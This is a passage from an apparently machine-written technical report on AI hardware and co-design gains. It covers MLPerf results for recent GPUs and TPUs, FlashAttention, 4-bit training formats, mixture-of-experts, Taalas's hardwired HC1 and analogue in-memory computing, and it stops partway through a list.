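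Some specialised chips were easier to use. Gaudi and the TPU had the most mature software after the GPUs, and Cerebras offered more than 30 ready-made models, though mostly for training. The TPU may have done well partly because Google had been developing software for TPUs for a decade.

Golden and colleagues conclude that hardware explains most of the differences in speed. They found no significant change in Groq's results across 13 software versions in six months, while switching off the main optimisations on the H100 made it up to 2.1 times slower. But a factor of 2.1 is as large as SambaNova's lead, so software matters more than they suggest. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a later example, in which software alone raised the throughput of the company's GB300 systems by up to 2.7 times between two rounds of the MLPerf tests.

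### Newer GPUs and TPUs

MLPerf covers newer chips than Golden and colleagues could test. Its training benchmarks measure how long a complete system takes to train a model to a set quality. In June, MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs them, added DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion for each token. The November 2026 results include Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 and its successor, Rubin, as well as Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood.

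Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that 8,192 GB300s finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 1.53 minutes, and Google gives 1.70 minutes for the same number of Ironwoods. The other times below are from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. Multiplying each time by the number of chips gives the chip time each system used.

| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |
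| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |

With 8,192 chips each, the GB300 was only 11% faster. Its lead per chip was about 25% in the smaller clusters, but it shrank because the GB300s lost more efficiency than the TPUs as the cluster grew. Tuning had a larger effect than either gap. NVIDIA had reported 2.02 minutes for 8,192 GB300s in June, and the time for that number of chips fell by a quarter in five months. Hardwareluxx warns against reading such results as a comparison of chips, since the results also depend on servers, networks and software versions.

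Google has narrowed the gap with Nvidia considerably. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* (2024) quotes the analyst Karl Freund, who found Nvidia's Blackwell more than four times as fast per chip as the TPU of that time, but warned that such a calculation is inaccurate. Two years later, Google's TPU, which is built only for AI, performs almost as well as a GPU of about the same age. This is good evidence that specialised chips can compete in training, but it gives no sign of a second shift like the one from CPUs to GPUs, because the TPU is still slightly behind.

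### One new GPU, four different gains

Rubin's gain over the GB300 depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Rubin's gain over the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 chips | 1.9 times the speed |
| MLPerf Inference, September 2026 | 2.5 to 3.7 times the speed |
| Kimi K3, a large model for AI agents | 11 times the throughput per watt |
| Nvidia's own presentation on work by AI agents | 67 times the throughput |

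The second and fourth figures are Nvidia's, as reported in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, which also lists chip power as 2,300 watts for Rubin and 1,400 for the GB300. Per watt, Rubin's performance is about 1.2 times the GB300's in training and 1.5 to 2.3 times in the inference tests. These gains equal at most about a year and a half of the usual progress.

The 11-fold gain would equal four years of progress in a single generation. It comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of systems doing the work of AI agents, and MLCommons has not yet verified the Rubin result. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives the underlying figures. When each user had to receive at least 50 tokens a second, 32 Rubin chips handled 1,024 requests at once, while 48 GB300s handled 48, or one per chip.

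The GB300 could therefore hardly use batching, and a lower speed requirement would probably let it narrow the gap considerably. Better software could also help, as it did in earlier tests. But many users want answers at that speed, and for them the gain would be large. If the gain holds up, the biggest recent improvement in fast inference will have come from a new GPU rather than from a specialised chip meant to beat GPUs.

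### Missing rivals and missing prices

MLPerf results cannot show how Rubin compares with specialised inference chips, because companies choose which tests to enter. Hardwareluxx's list of the largest training systems in the November round contains only chips from Nvidia, Google and AMD, with no Trainium. AMD's largest entry had 128 chips, far too few to compare with the big clusters. According to taekim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google entered no TPU in two successive rounds of the inference tests, including the one published in April 2026. The Decoder says Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different models and system sizes in that round, and each emphasised the numbers that suited it. Koparkar says Rubin also leads on AgentX, an inference benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but gives no figures.

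None of these tests includes a price. Jouppi and colleagues called the total cost of owning a chip the best measure for a data centre, but Google would not publish what it paid, so they used power as a substitute. Power is a poor guide to cost when one company buys chips at a price that includes the supplier's profit and another designs its own. On the November training results, Ironwood needs about 1.25 times as many chips as the GB300 for the same work. It would be cheaper overall if each Ironwood chip, including its share of the network, power and building, cost less than 80% as much as a GB300 on the same basis.

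## Experiments that change model, software and chip together

Benchmarks such as MLPerf run the same model on every chip, so they leave out gains from redesigning the model and software to suit the hardware. Engineers have measured such gains in attention, number formats, sparsity and whole systems. A single change has typically made part of the work 1.5 to 6 times as fast, but the complete model speeds up much less.

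### Fitting attention to the memory system

In the attention step of a transformer, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score, so N tokens produce an N by N table of scores. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the chip uses these weights to average the values. The standard program wrote the whole table to HBM, read it back for softmax, wrote out the weights, and read them back to average the values.

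Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided this traffic by processing the table in small tiles that fit in SRAM. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which the chip doesn't know until it has seen the last tile. The solution is to keep running totals for each row:

1. Load the queries, keys and values for one tile into SRAM, and multiply queries by keys to get the scores.
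2. Find the largest score so far in the row, m. Subtracting it from every score keeps the exponentials from overflowing.
3. If the new tile has raised the maximum from m to m′, multiply the old totals by e^(m − m′) to put them on the new scale.
4. Add the new exponentials to a running sum, and the exponentials times the values to a running output.
5. After the last tile, divide the output by the sum.

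If the largest score rises from 2 to 5, for example, the chip multiplies the old totals by e⁻³, or about 0.05. The result matches the standard program's, apart from rounding. Training uses the scores again later, and FlashAttention recalculates them because that is faster than fetching them from HBM.

For the attention step of GPT-2 medium on an A100, the method increased arithmetic by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4. The step ran 5.7 times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The speedup in training whole models depended on the baseline. GPT-2 trained three times as fast as with two widely used programs, but BERT trained only 15% faster than the record in the MLPerf benchmark, whose code was already highly tuned.

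### A rewrite for every GPU

The first version of FlashAttention used only 25% to 40% of the A100's peak arithmetic speed. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divided the work better among the chip's processors and reached 50% to 73%. On the next GPU, the H100, the same program reached only 35%. The H100 can multiply matrices and fetch data while it does other work, but FlashAttention-2 started each step only after the previous one had finished. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) split the work between two groups of threads, so that one calculates softmax while the other multiplies matrices.

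That program doesn't run on Nvidia's B200, which lacks the H100's matrix instructions. The B200 also has a different bottleneck, because Nvidia doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but left the circuit for exponentials unchanged. On a typical tile, the two now take 1,024 clock cycles each. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) moves 10% to 25% of the exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic circuits, which approximate them with a polynomial, and skips the rescaling in step 3 unless the maximum has risen enough to matter. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) removes more of this work, for a further average gain of 7.3%.

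| Version | GPU | Gain | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 5.7 times standard attention | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | about 2 times version 1 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 1.5 to 2 times version 2 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (March 2026) | B200 | up to 1.3 times Nvidia's own library | up to 71% |
| Stashuk and colleagues (September 2026) | B200 | 1.07 times version 4 | – |

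Since version 2, the rewrites of FlashAttention have mostly allowed it to use the added speed of new chips. The best speed rose about sevenfold between FlashAttention-2 on the A100 and FlashAttention-4 on the B200, and so did the peak speed of the chips. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71% of the B200's peak at 16-bit precision, so better software could make it at most 1.4 times as fast at that precision.

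The chips have also changed in response to this bottleneck. Nvidia doubled the speed of exponentials in the B300, and says Rubin computes them at four times the B200's rate at 16 bits. Each change means more work for programmers. PyTorch reports that its flexible attention code was only slightly slower than hand-tuned code on earlier GPUs, but fell far behind on Blackwell because its programming tool could not express the new techniques. Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (2026) describes how the company's engineers have already begun adapting their low-level code to Rubin.

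### Training in 4 bits

Blackwell also supports a 4-bit format called MXFP4. It has the same 15 values as NVFP4, but 32 neighbouring numbers share a scale factor instead of 16. The scale must also be a power of two, while NVFP4's can take finer steps.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 13. The largest 4-bit value is 6, so the ideal scale is 13 divided by 6, or about 2.2. NVFP4 can come close to that, but MXFP4 has to round up to 4. MXFP4 then stores 13 as 3 times 4, or 12, and never uses its two largest values, 4 and 6. It also rounds everything below 1 to zero, while NVFP4 does so only below about 0.54. The finer scales use little extra memory, since NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 takes 4.25.

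Training in 4 bits is harder than running a finished model in 4 bits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of corrections to the weights. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes four remedies:

- About 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in 16 bits.
- Before rounding, a mathematical transform spreads unusually large values over their neighbours.
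- Weights share scales in square blocks, so that they round the same way in both directions of training.
- Corrections round up or down at random, in proportion to their distance from the two nearest values. A value of 1.1 becomes 1.5 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise, so the average is right.

Researchers usually measure a model's quality by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Three papers add to NVIDIA's original runs. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best features of several methods. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared the two formats on a Llama model, and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested a better way to handle large values on a small model.

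| Source | Weights | Training tokens | Extra loss with NVFP4 | Extra loss with MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% (against 8 bits) | – |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | – |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | – |
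| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 1.3% | 2.1% to 6.5% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.6% | – |

Every row except the first compares 4-bit training with 16-bit training. Using 4 bits seems to increase the loss less in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) puts the increase below 1% for a model that uses 3 billion weights per token and below 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a gap of about 0.3% at two points in a much longer run. That run later became unstable, but switching to 16 bits didn't help, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

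Closing even a 1% gap in loss can take much more training. In the 8-billion-weight comparison, MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4, whose loss was one percentage point lower. If the same relation held for NVFP4's own gap of 1.5%, matching the 16-bit model would take about 60% more tokens, and the fourfold advantage in peak arithmetic would shrink to 2.5-fold. A gap of 0.3% would require only about 10% more tokens.

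Tests of ability suggest that the loss gap matters less than this implies. The 12-billion-weight model trained in 4 bits scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits, though it did about three points worse on coding. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Super in 4 bits from start to finish, except for the layers it keeps at higher precision. That model has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion per token, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a copy to 8 bits late in training improved the loss but not scores on practical tasks. Four-bit training has therefore moved from research to products, at least at NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

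Trained models lose little quality on most tasks when they run in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a 4-bit model and its 16-bit original both scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the original scored 24.4% and the 4-bit model 22.1%, about a tenth lower.

### How low the formats can go

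Several results suggest that training is already near the lowest precision at which it works. When Agrusa's team used 4-bit numbers for every linear layer of the 8-billion-weight model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Poorer methods often looked better than good ones at first, and the ranking settled only well past 150 billion tokens. A short experiment with an even smaller format could therefore look successful and still fail at full length.

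Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted formulas to more than 465 small training runs. They treated a model with coarser weights as equivalent to a smaller model with precise ones. If the compute needed for training is proportional to the number of bits, the formulas put the best precision at about 7 or 8 bits, because below that a smaller model with more bits does better. They also found that rounding a finished model does more damage the longer it has trained. Their runs used coarser scale factors than NVFP4, and the later 4-bit runs did better than the formulas would suggest, so 7 bits is not a hard limit. The formulas do explain why each further halving of the number of bits should help less than the one before.

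BitNet, a line of research at Microsoft, is the best evidence that weights can be stored in even fewer bits. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits, and multiplying by it requires only adding, subtracting or skipping a number. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model with 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2% on a set of standard tests and used 0.4 gigabytes of memory, while Qwen2.5 1.5B, a 16-bit model, averaged 55.2% and used 2.6 gigabytes.

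This is an impressive result for a small model, but it doesn't greatly reduce the resources needed for training, because the training program keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. The numbers passed between layers also take 8 bits each. Compared with NVFP4, three-valued weights would cut the memory needed for weights by at most a factor of 2.8, equivalent to less than four years of progress at the trend rate for memory bandwidth. Nobody has shown that three-valued weights work in a very large model.

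### The sparsity that chips offered and the sparsity that models used

A sparse network skips some of its calculations. The A100 supports a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four weights are deleted. By Dally's count, this doubles peak speed, but few large language models use it.

One reason is that 4-bit formats offer a similar gain without removing any weights. In 8 bits, the two weights kept from each group of four take 16 bits, plus 2 bits each to record their positions, which averages 5 bits for each original weight. NVFP4 takes only 4.5 bits per weight, and on Blackwell it also doubles peak speed compared with 8 bits. A designer could combine the two methods, but the model would then have to tolerate both the missing weights and the lower precision.

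Models have instead adopted mixture-of-experts, in which a layer contains many separate sub-networks, or experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses about one in 18 of its weights for each token. Patel and Singh point out that this suits chips less well than 2:4 sparsity, because the choice of experts is unpredictable, and the chips must hold all the experts in memory and send tokens between them. Mixture-of-experts succeeded anyway, probably because it saves much more computation. The model also learns with its experts from the start of training, instead of having weights removed afterwards, and each expert still uses ordinary matrix multiplication.

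Sparse attention applies a similar idea to earlier tokens. In 2022, a version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of the score table was two to four times as fast as the full version. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one in a preliminary step that takes little compute. With 128,000 tokens of context, the main attention step reads only one in 62 of those tokens, although the preliminary step still scans them all.

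Nvidia has since found a new use for its 2:4 circuits. It says Rubin can keep two of every four attention scores while a model runs, which halves the work of softmax and of the multiplication after it. This doesn't require deleting weights, so it may catch on even though the original use did not. Nvidia calls the method safe but gives no accuracy figures. Rubin also fetches the weights of scattered experts more efficiently, which is an example of Nvidia adapting a chip to a model design that was already dominant.

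### DeepSeek and restricted chips

US export rules gave DeepSeek an unusually strong reason to attempt co-design. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 for China whose links to other GPUs run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how they shaped the model around this hardware:

- **Smaller cache.** The model compresses the keys and values of earlier tokens into one short list. It stores 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model from Meta.
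- **Less arithmetic.** Thanks to its experts, training takes about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth of Llama's 2,448 billion.
- **Less traffic between servers.** Links within a server are about four times as fast as those between servers. The router therefore sends each token to experts on at most four servers.
- **8-bit training.** In trials on smaller models, this raised the loss by less than 0.25%.
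- **Two tokens at a time.** The model also guesses the token after next. The guess is right 80% to 90% of the time, which makes generation about 1.8 times as fast.

The tenfold saving in arithmetic is the largest number here, but using Llama as the baseline makes it look more impressive, because Meta had chosen not to use experts. The restricted links explain the routing rule better than they explain the use of experts, which would save arithmetic on any chip with enough memory.

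The H800 adds up 8-bit products with too little precision, so DeepSeek had to move partial sums to other circuits. It also had to apply fine-grained scales in software, and it used up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processors to manage communication. The paper recommends that chip makers provide more precise addition, built-in scaling, and dedicated circuits that handle traffic within and between servers in the same way. Nvidia's Blackwell already applies block scales inside its matrix instructions, and Rubin lets a receiving GPU track when a transfer is complete, which reduces coordination overhead. Both features address problems DeepSeek described, though Nvidia may well have planned them without its advice.

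DeepSeek then began to fit its models to Chinese chips. For V3.1, released in August 2025, it chose a power-of-two scale format that it said would suit the next generation of those chips. Huawei supported V3.2-Exp on its Ascend chips from the day the model was released.

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results for Ascend in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They adapted DeepSeek-R1, which shares V3's design, to a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. These chips have no FP8 circuits, so the team converted the model to 8-bit integers. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second, with a delay below 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's own service averaged about 1,850 tokens a second per H800. Huawei took part in the study, and a controlled test is easier than a live service, but the result suggests that software fitted to a chip can make up for a good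 deal of missing hardware support.

### Multiplying the gains

Multiplying the gains from different techniques overstates their combined effect, because each gain applies to only part of the work. Multiplying 5.7 from FlashAttention, 4 from 4-bit arithmetic, 10 from mixture-of-experts models and 2 from 2:4 sparsity gives 456, or about ten years of progress at the rate Nvidia's efficiency has improved.

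Suppose training a conventional model in 16 bits takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on the linear layers (the matrix multiplications outside attention), 30 on attention and 10 on everything else. These shares are illustrative, and attention takes a larger share with longer texts.

| Change, added in turn | Linear layers | Attention | Everything else | Total hours | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
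| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| FlashAttention (5.7 times) | 60 | 5.3 | 10 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 bits in 85% of linear layers (4 times) | 21.8 | 5.3 | 10 | 37.0 | 2.7 |
| Experts (10 times) | 2.2 | 5.3 | 10 | 17.4 | 5.7 |
| 2:4 sparsity (2 times) | 1.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 16.4 | 6.1 |

The combined gain is a factor of 6.1. The last doubling adds only 7%, because the linear layers account for little of the remaining time. The combined figure is generous because it ignores the time chips spend sending tokens to experts. If 4-bit training needed 36% more tokens to reach the same quality, the gain would fall to 4.5, equal to about two and a half years of the trend.

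Measurements of low-precision attention show the same effect. Blackwell chips such as the B200 multiply 8-bit numbers at twice the 16-bit rate, but Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026), in *FLAMIA*, made attention in training only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast on a B200. Their version with everything in 4 bits was slower because the chip spent so much time converting numbers. Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, made 4-bit attention up to 2.13 times as fast as 16-bit attention in trained models where each token can draw on both earlier and later tokens. In language models that write text, each token can draw only on earlier ones. When Hu trained such a model with 8 billion weights, a mixture of 4 and 8 bits made a complete training step at most 1.14 times as fast.

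Softmax is the shared bottleneck in these cases. Using fewer bits per number speeds up the multiplications before and after softmax, but not its exponentials. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) finds that softmax limits the speed below 8 bits. In *Attn-QAT* (2026), one of the two multiplications was slower in 4 bits than in 16 bits on long texts, counting the time to convert to 4 bits.

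Quality losses can also combine. In Hu's experiments, every training run that used MXFP4 for the attention weights and values broke down. Velikonivtsev and colleagues found a subtler fault. A language model in training must not have access to the tokens it has to predict, but a scaling factor shared by several tokens depends on all of them, including later ones. One model learned to exploit this leak, so its loss looked better with the faulty program but was worse when measured with exact attention.

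Gains multiply when they reduce the same bottleneck. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that giving a model fewer sets of keys and values leaves less data for FlashAttention to move, so the two methods reinforce each other. The largest example is decoding for a single user, where the time depends mainly on reading weights. Llama 3.1 405B in 16 bits requires reading 810 gigabytes for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a model of at least similar quality, would require about 21 gigabytes in NVFP4. This 39-fold reduction equals almost 13 years of progress in memory bandwidth.

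This comes closer to a step change than any other co-design result on record. But the reduction shrinks to 2.1-fold with a few hundred users at once, because their tokens together need nearly all the experts and the chips must read about 377 gigabytes. Delays between chips would also keep a single user from getting the full gain. The gain didn't arrive in one hardware generation either. The experts came from research that began years earlier, and the 4-bit circuits came with Blackwell.

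For complete training runs and busy services, co-design has therefore produced a series of roughly 1.5- to 4-fold gains over several years. Those gains helped create the trend, so they are hard to count as a jump above it. Some sources of further gains are also shrinking, since attention already uses most of the chip's peak speed and weights can be compressed by less than another factor of three before each has only three possible values. Sparser models have more room to improve, but each additional expert takes up memory, so their designers will depend on chip makers for more capacity and faster links.

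## Prototypes and simulations of radically different hardware

Reading weights from memory limits how fast today's chips can answer a single user, and some designers want to remove that step instead of speeding it up. They build the weights into the chip, or calculate with electric currents, random noise, light or spikes. Some claim gains of 100-fold to 10,000-fold. Most of the largest figures come from simulations, cover only one step of a model, or depend on a weak comparison. The best-supported figure is for Taalas's HC1, a finished chip that runs a small language model many times faster than a GPU for one user.

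### A language model in silicon

Taalas, a start-up founded in Toronto in 2023, makes chips that each run a single model. The HC1, which it unveiled in February 2026, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The weights sit in mask ROM, a memory whose contents cannot change after manufacture. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, as saying that one transistor can both store a 4-bit weight and do the multiplication for it. Taalas keeps the method secret. SRAM on the same chip holds the data that has to change, such as the KV cache and small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

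The HC1's weights are fixed in the chip, so it doesn't have to read them from HBM. To match its speed of about 17,000 tokens a second, a chip that read 8 billion 4-bit weights from HBM for every token would need 68 terabytes a second of bandwidth, 20 times that of an H100. By the energy figures for HBM given earlier, the reads alone would use 1,600 to 3,600 watts, while the whole HC1 card draws about 200 watts.

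Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* calls Taalas's chip nearly ten times as fast as the best rival. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports the company's claim of 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power. Taalas says that it tested its own chip and Nvidia's B200 itself, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives measured speeds of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens a second. The speed is probably real, since anyone can try the company's demonstration.

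If single-user speed grew at the past rate of memory bandwidth, a 73-fold gain would take 15 years and a 10-fold gain would take eight. For one user and one small model, the HC1 therefore comes close to a step change, or achieves one if the GPU is the baseline, so the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

A 73-fold lead implies that the H200 produced about 233 tokens a second. Its memory bandwidth allows up to 300 with 16-bit weights and 1,200 with 4-bit weights. The HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which Bajic admits makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. If the H200 used 4-bit weights and ran at its memory limit, the HC1's lead would be 14-fold. Real GPUs fall well short of that limit, so a fair figure is between 14 and 73.

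Software can also raise a GPU's speed for one user. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* describes eight B200s generating more than 1,000 tokens a second for a single user, on a model that uses only some of its 400 billion weights for each token. Software changes had quadrupled their speed, partly by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check.

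### What the HC1 comparison left out

Most operators care about total output as well as speed for each user. SemiAnalysis points out that batching on GPUs raises total output but slows generation for each user. In MLPerf results from September 2025, NVIDIA reported 15,284 tokens a second from one GPU on the same Llama model, with each user getting at least 33 a second. That total is nearly the HC1's output, divided among as many as 460 users.

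If that GPU drew 1,400 watts, as a GB300 does, and if the HC1 serves its users one after another, the HC1 produced about eight times as many tokens per joule. This equals about six years of progress in efficiency at a fixed number format. It is an excellent result for a first chip on an older 6-nanometre process, especially as Taalas had spent only $30 million, but it is far less than the 730-fold gain implied by "73 times the speed at a tenth of the power".

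The speed tests also used short texts of about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. By Patel and Singh's figures, this model's KV cache grows to 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. The HC1 has no HBM, and a similarly sized piece of Cerebras's wafer holds only 0.8 gigabytes of SRAM. Long documents would therefore need a different arrangement, probably with external memory, which would bring back some of the memory traffic that the design avoids.

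Larger models need many chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The Next Platform guesses that the system would need around 35 cards. At that speed, each token would have 83 microseconds to pass through all the cards. If each handover between cards took 1.5 microseconds, the delay that Davies and colleagues assumed between GPUs, the 34 handovers would take 51 microseconds, leaving 32 for the calculation. The HC1 takes about 59 microseconds per token on a model that uses less than a quarter as many weights. To reach the simulated speed, Taalas would need faster links and a faster chip, or a way to produce several tokens at once.

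### A hardwired design for a larger model

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a 16-chip system to run GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. The researchers laid out the main circuits for a 5-nanometre process and simulated the complete system, but did not manufacture it.

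The obvious approach, a separate circuit for every weight, would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon. This would have to be split into more than 200 chips, each with its own photomasks, the stencils a factory uses to print a chip, and the masks alone would cost about $6 billion. Liu and colleagues instead store the weights in the pattern of the wires:

1. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, so the circuit for each output has 16 regions, one for each value.
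2. A wire takes each of the 2,880 inputs to the region that matches its weight.
3. Each region adds up its inputs.
4. The circuit multiplies each of the 16 sums by that region's value and adds the results.

Because 3a + 3b equals 3(a + b), the circuit gets the same answer with 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The 16 chips differ only in some upper layers of wiring, so they can share 60 of their 70 masks. Liu and colleagues estimate a one-time cost of $184 million.

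In the simulation, the system produced 249,960 tokens a second, a reported 5,555 times the throughput of an H100, with 1,047 times its energy efficiency. But the H100 in that comparison produced only 45 tokens a second. GPT-oss 120B uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, so an H100's memory bandwidth would allow more than 1,000 tokens a second even for one user. The hardwired system handles up to 216 requests at once, or 1,157 tokens a second for each. If the H100 was serving a single request, the gain for each user is 26-fold, and the rest comes from serving 216 requests at once with 16 times as much silicon.

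The same baseline weakens the cost estimate. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with a new model every year, their systems would deliver 8.6 times the throughput per dollar of H100s. They compare eight of their systems with 10,000 H100s, again producing 45 tokens a second each. If batching made each H100 nine times as fast, which seems easily achievable, the advantage would disappear. An owner could regain it by building many more systems to spread the design cost, but only with enough demand for that one model.

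### Replacing the model

To switch models, a GPU owner only has to load a new file, but an owner of hardwired chips has to buy new ones, because changing the manufacturing masks doesn't alter chips that are already installed.

Designing the replacement chip is relatively cheap. Taalas changes only two of the chip's 100-plus layers and says adapting it to a new model takes about two months. Liu and colleagues estimate that an update would cost $44.3 million, about a quarter of the initial cost. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising the chip for it. That comparison is reasonable for a company that trains its own models, but less relevant to one that downloads them for free.

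The hardware's short life is the larger expense. A chip used for one year costs four times as much per year as an equally priced chip used for four. Bajic says the HC1 costs 20 times less to build than its rivals. An advantage that large would outweigh the cost of replacing the chip every year, but a two- or threefold advantage would not.

AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and that it planned systems combining Taalas's technology with AMD's GPUs. The pairing makes sense because the GPUs could run whatever changes often. Drafting tokens doesn't require the newest model, so a hardwired chip could also draft them for a larger model on the GPUs to check.

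### Multiplying with voltages and currents

Analogue in-memory computing also leaves the weights in place, but it can rewrite them. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, which is how easily the cell lets current through. The input is applied as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies the input by the weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents from all the cells on a shared wire add up. If inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts reach cells of 3 and 2 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 microamps. A grid of such cells can multiply a matrix by a list of inputs in one step.

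The accuracy of analog in-memory computing depends on its memory cells. The chip may write a slightly wrong value to a cell, the value may drift, and each reading adds noise. Voltage also drops along the wires, so distant cells contribute too little to the result. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) models such errors in IBM's phase-change memory, which stores a value as the proportion of a material that is crystalline. Adding random noise during training prepared a network for noisy readings and rounding, but worked less well against voltage loss, probably because voltage loss is systematic and depends on a cell's position and what its neighbours are doing.

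The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip must convert numbers to voltages, then convert the resulting currents back to numbers. The converters use much of the area and energy. A larger grid does more multiplications for every output it converts: 64 in a 64 by 64 grid and 512 in a 512 by 512 grid. But a larger grid also has longer wires, which lose more voltage.

Measured gains have been modest. In 2023, IBM described in *Nature* a 14-nanometre analogue speech-recognition chip that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is about 4.4 times the peak 8-bit efficiency of an H100, or a little over four years of efficiency gains at a fixed number format. The largest network tested had 45 million weights, spread over five chips.

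Papers on new designs often report larger gains. *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning* (Vahdatpour and Zhang, 2026) cites one design, HASTILY, with 16 to 36 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A40, a GPU of the same generation as the A100. HASTILY also calculates softmax inside the memory, which addresses a bottleneck that remains when multiplication is made faster. But Vahdatpour and Zhang warn that benchmarks in this field often rely on idealised measures that underestimate real energy use.

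### Attention inside the memory

The keys and values of attention are harder to keep in analogue memory than weights, because the chip has to write new ones for every token. Phase-change memory and flash are too slow to write and wear out. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, propose gain cells, which store a value as charge on a tiny capacitor and can be read without losing it. Their circuit works as follows:

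1. It writes the new token's key into one array and its value into another, replacing the oldest token.
2. The query enters the first array as pulses of varying length, and the currents add up to a score for each stored token.
3. A small circuit turns each positive score directly into a pulse for the second array and drops the negative ones.
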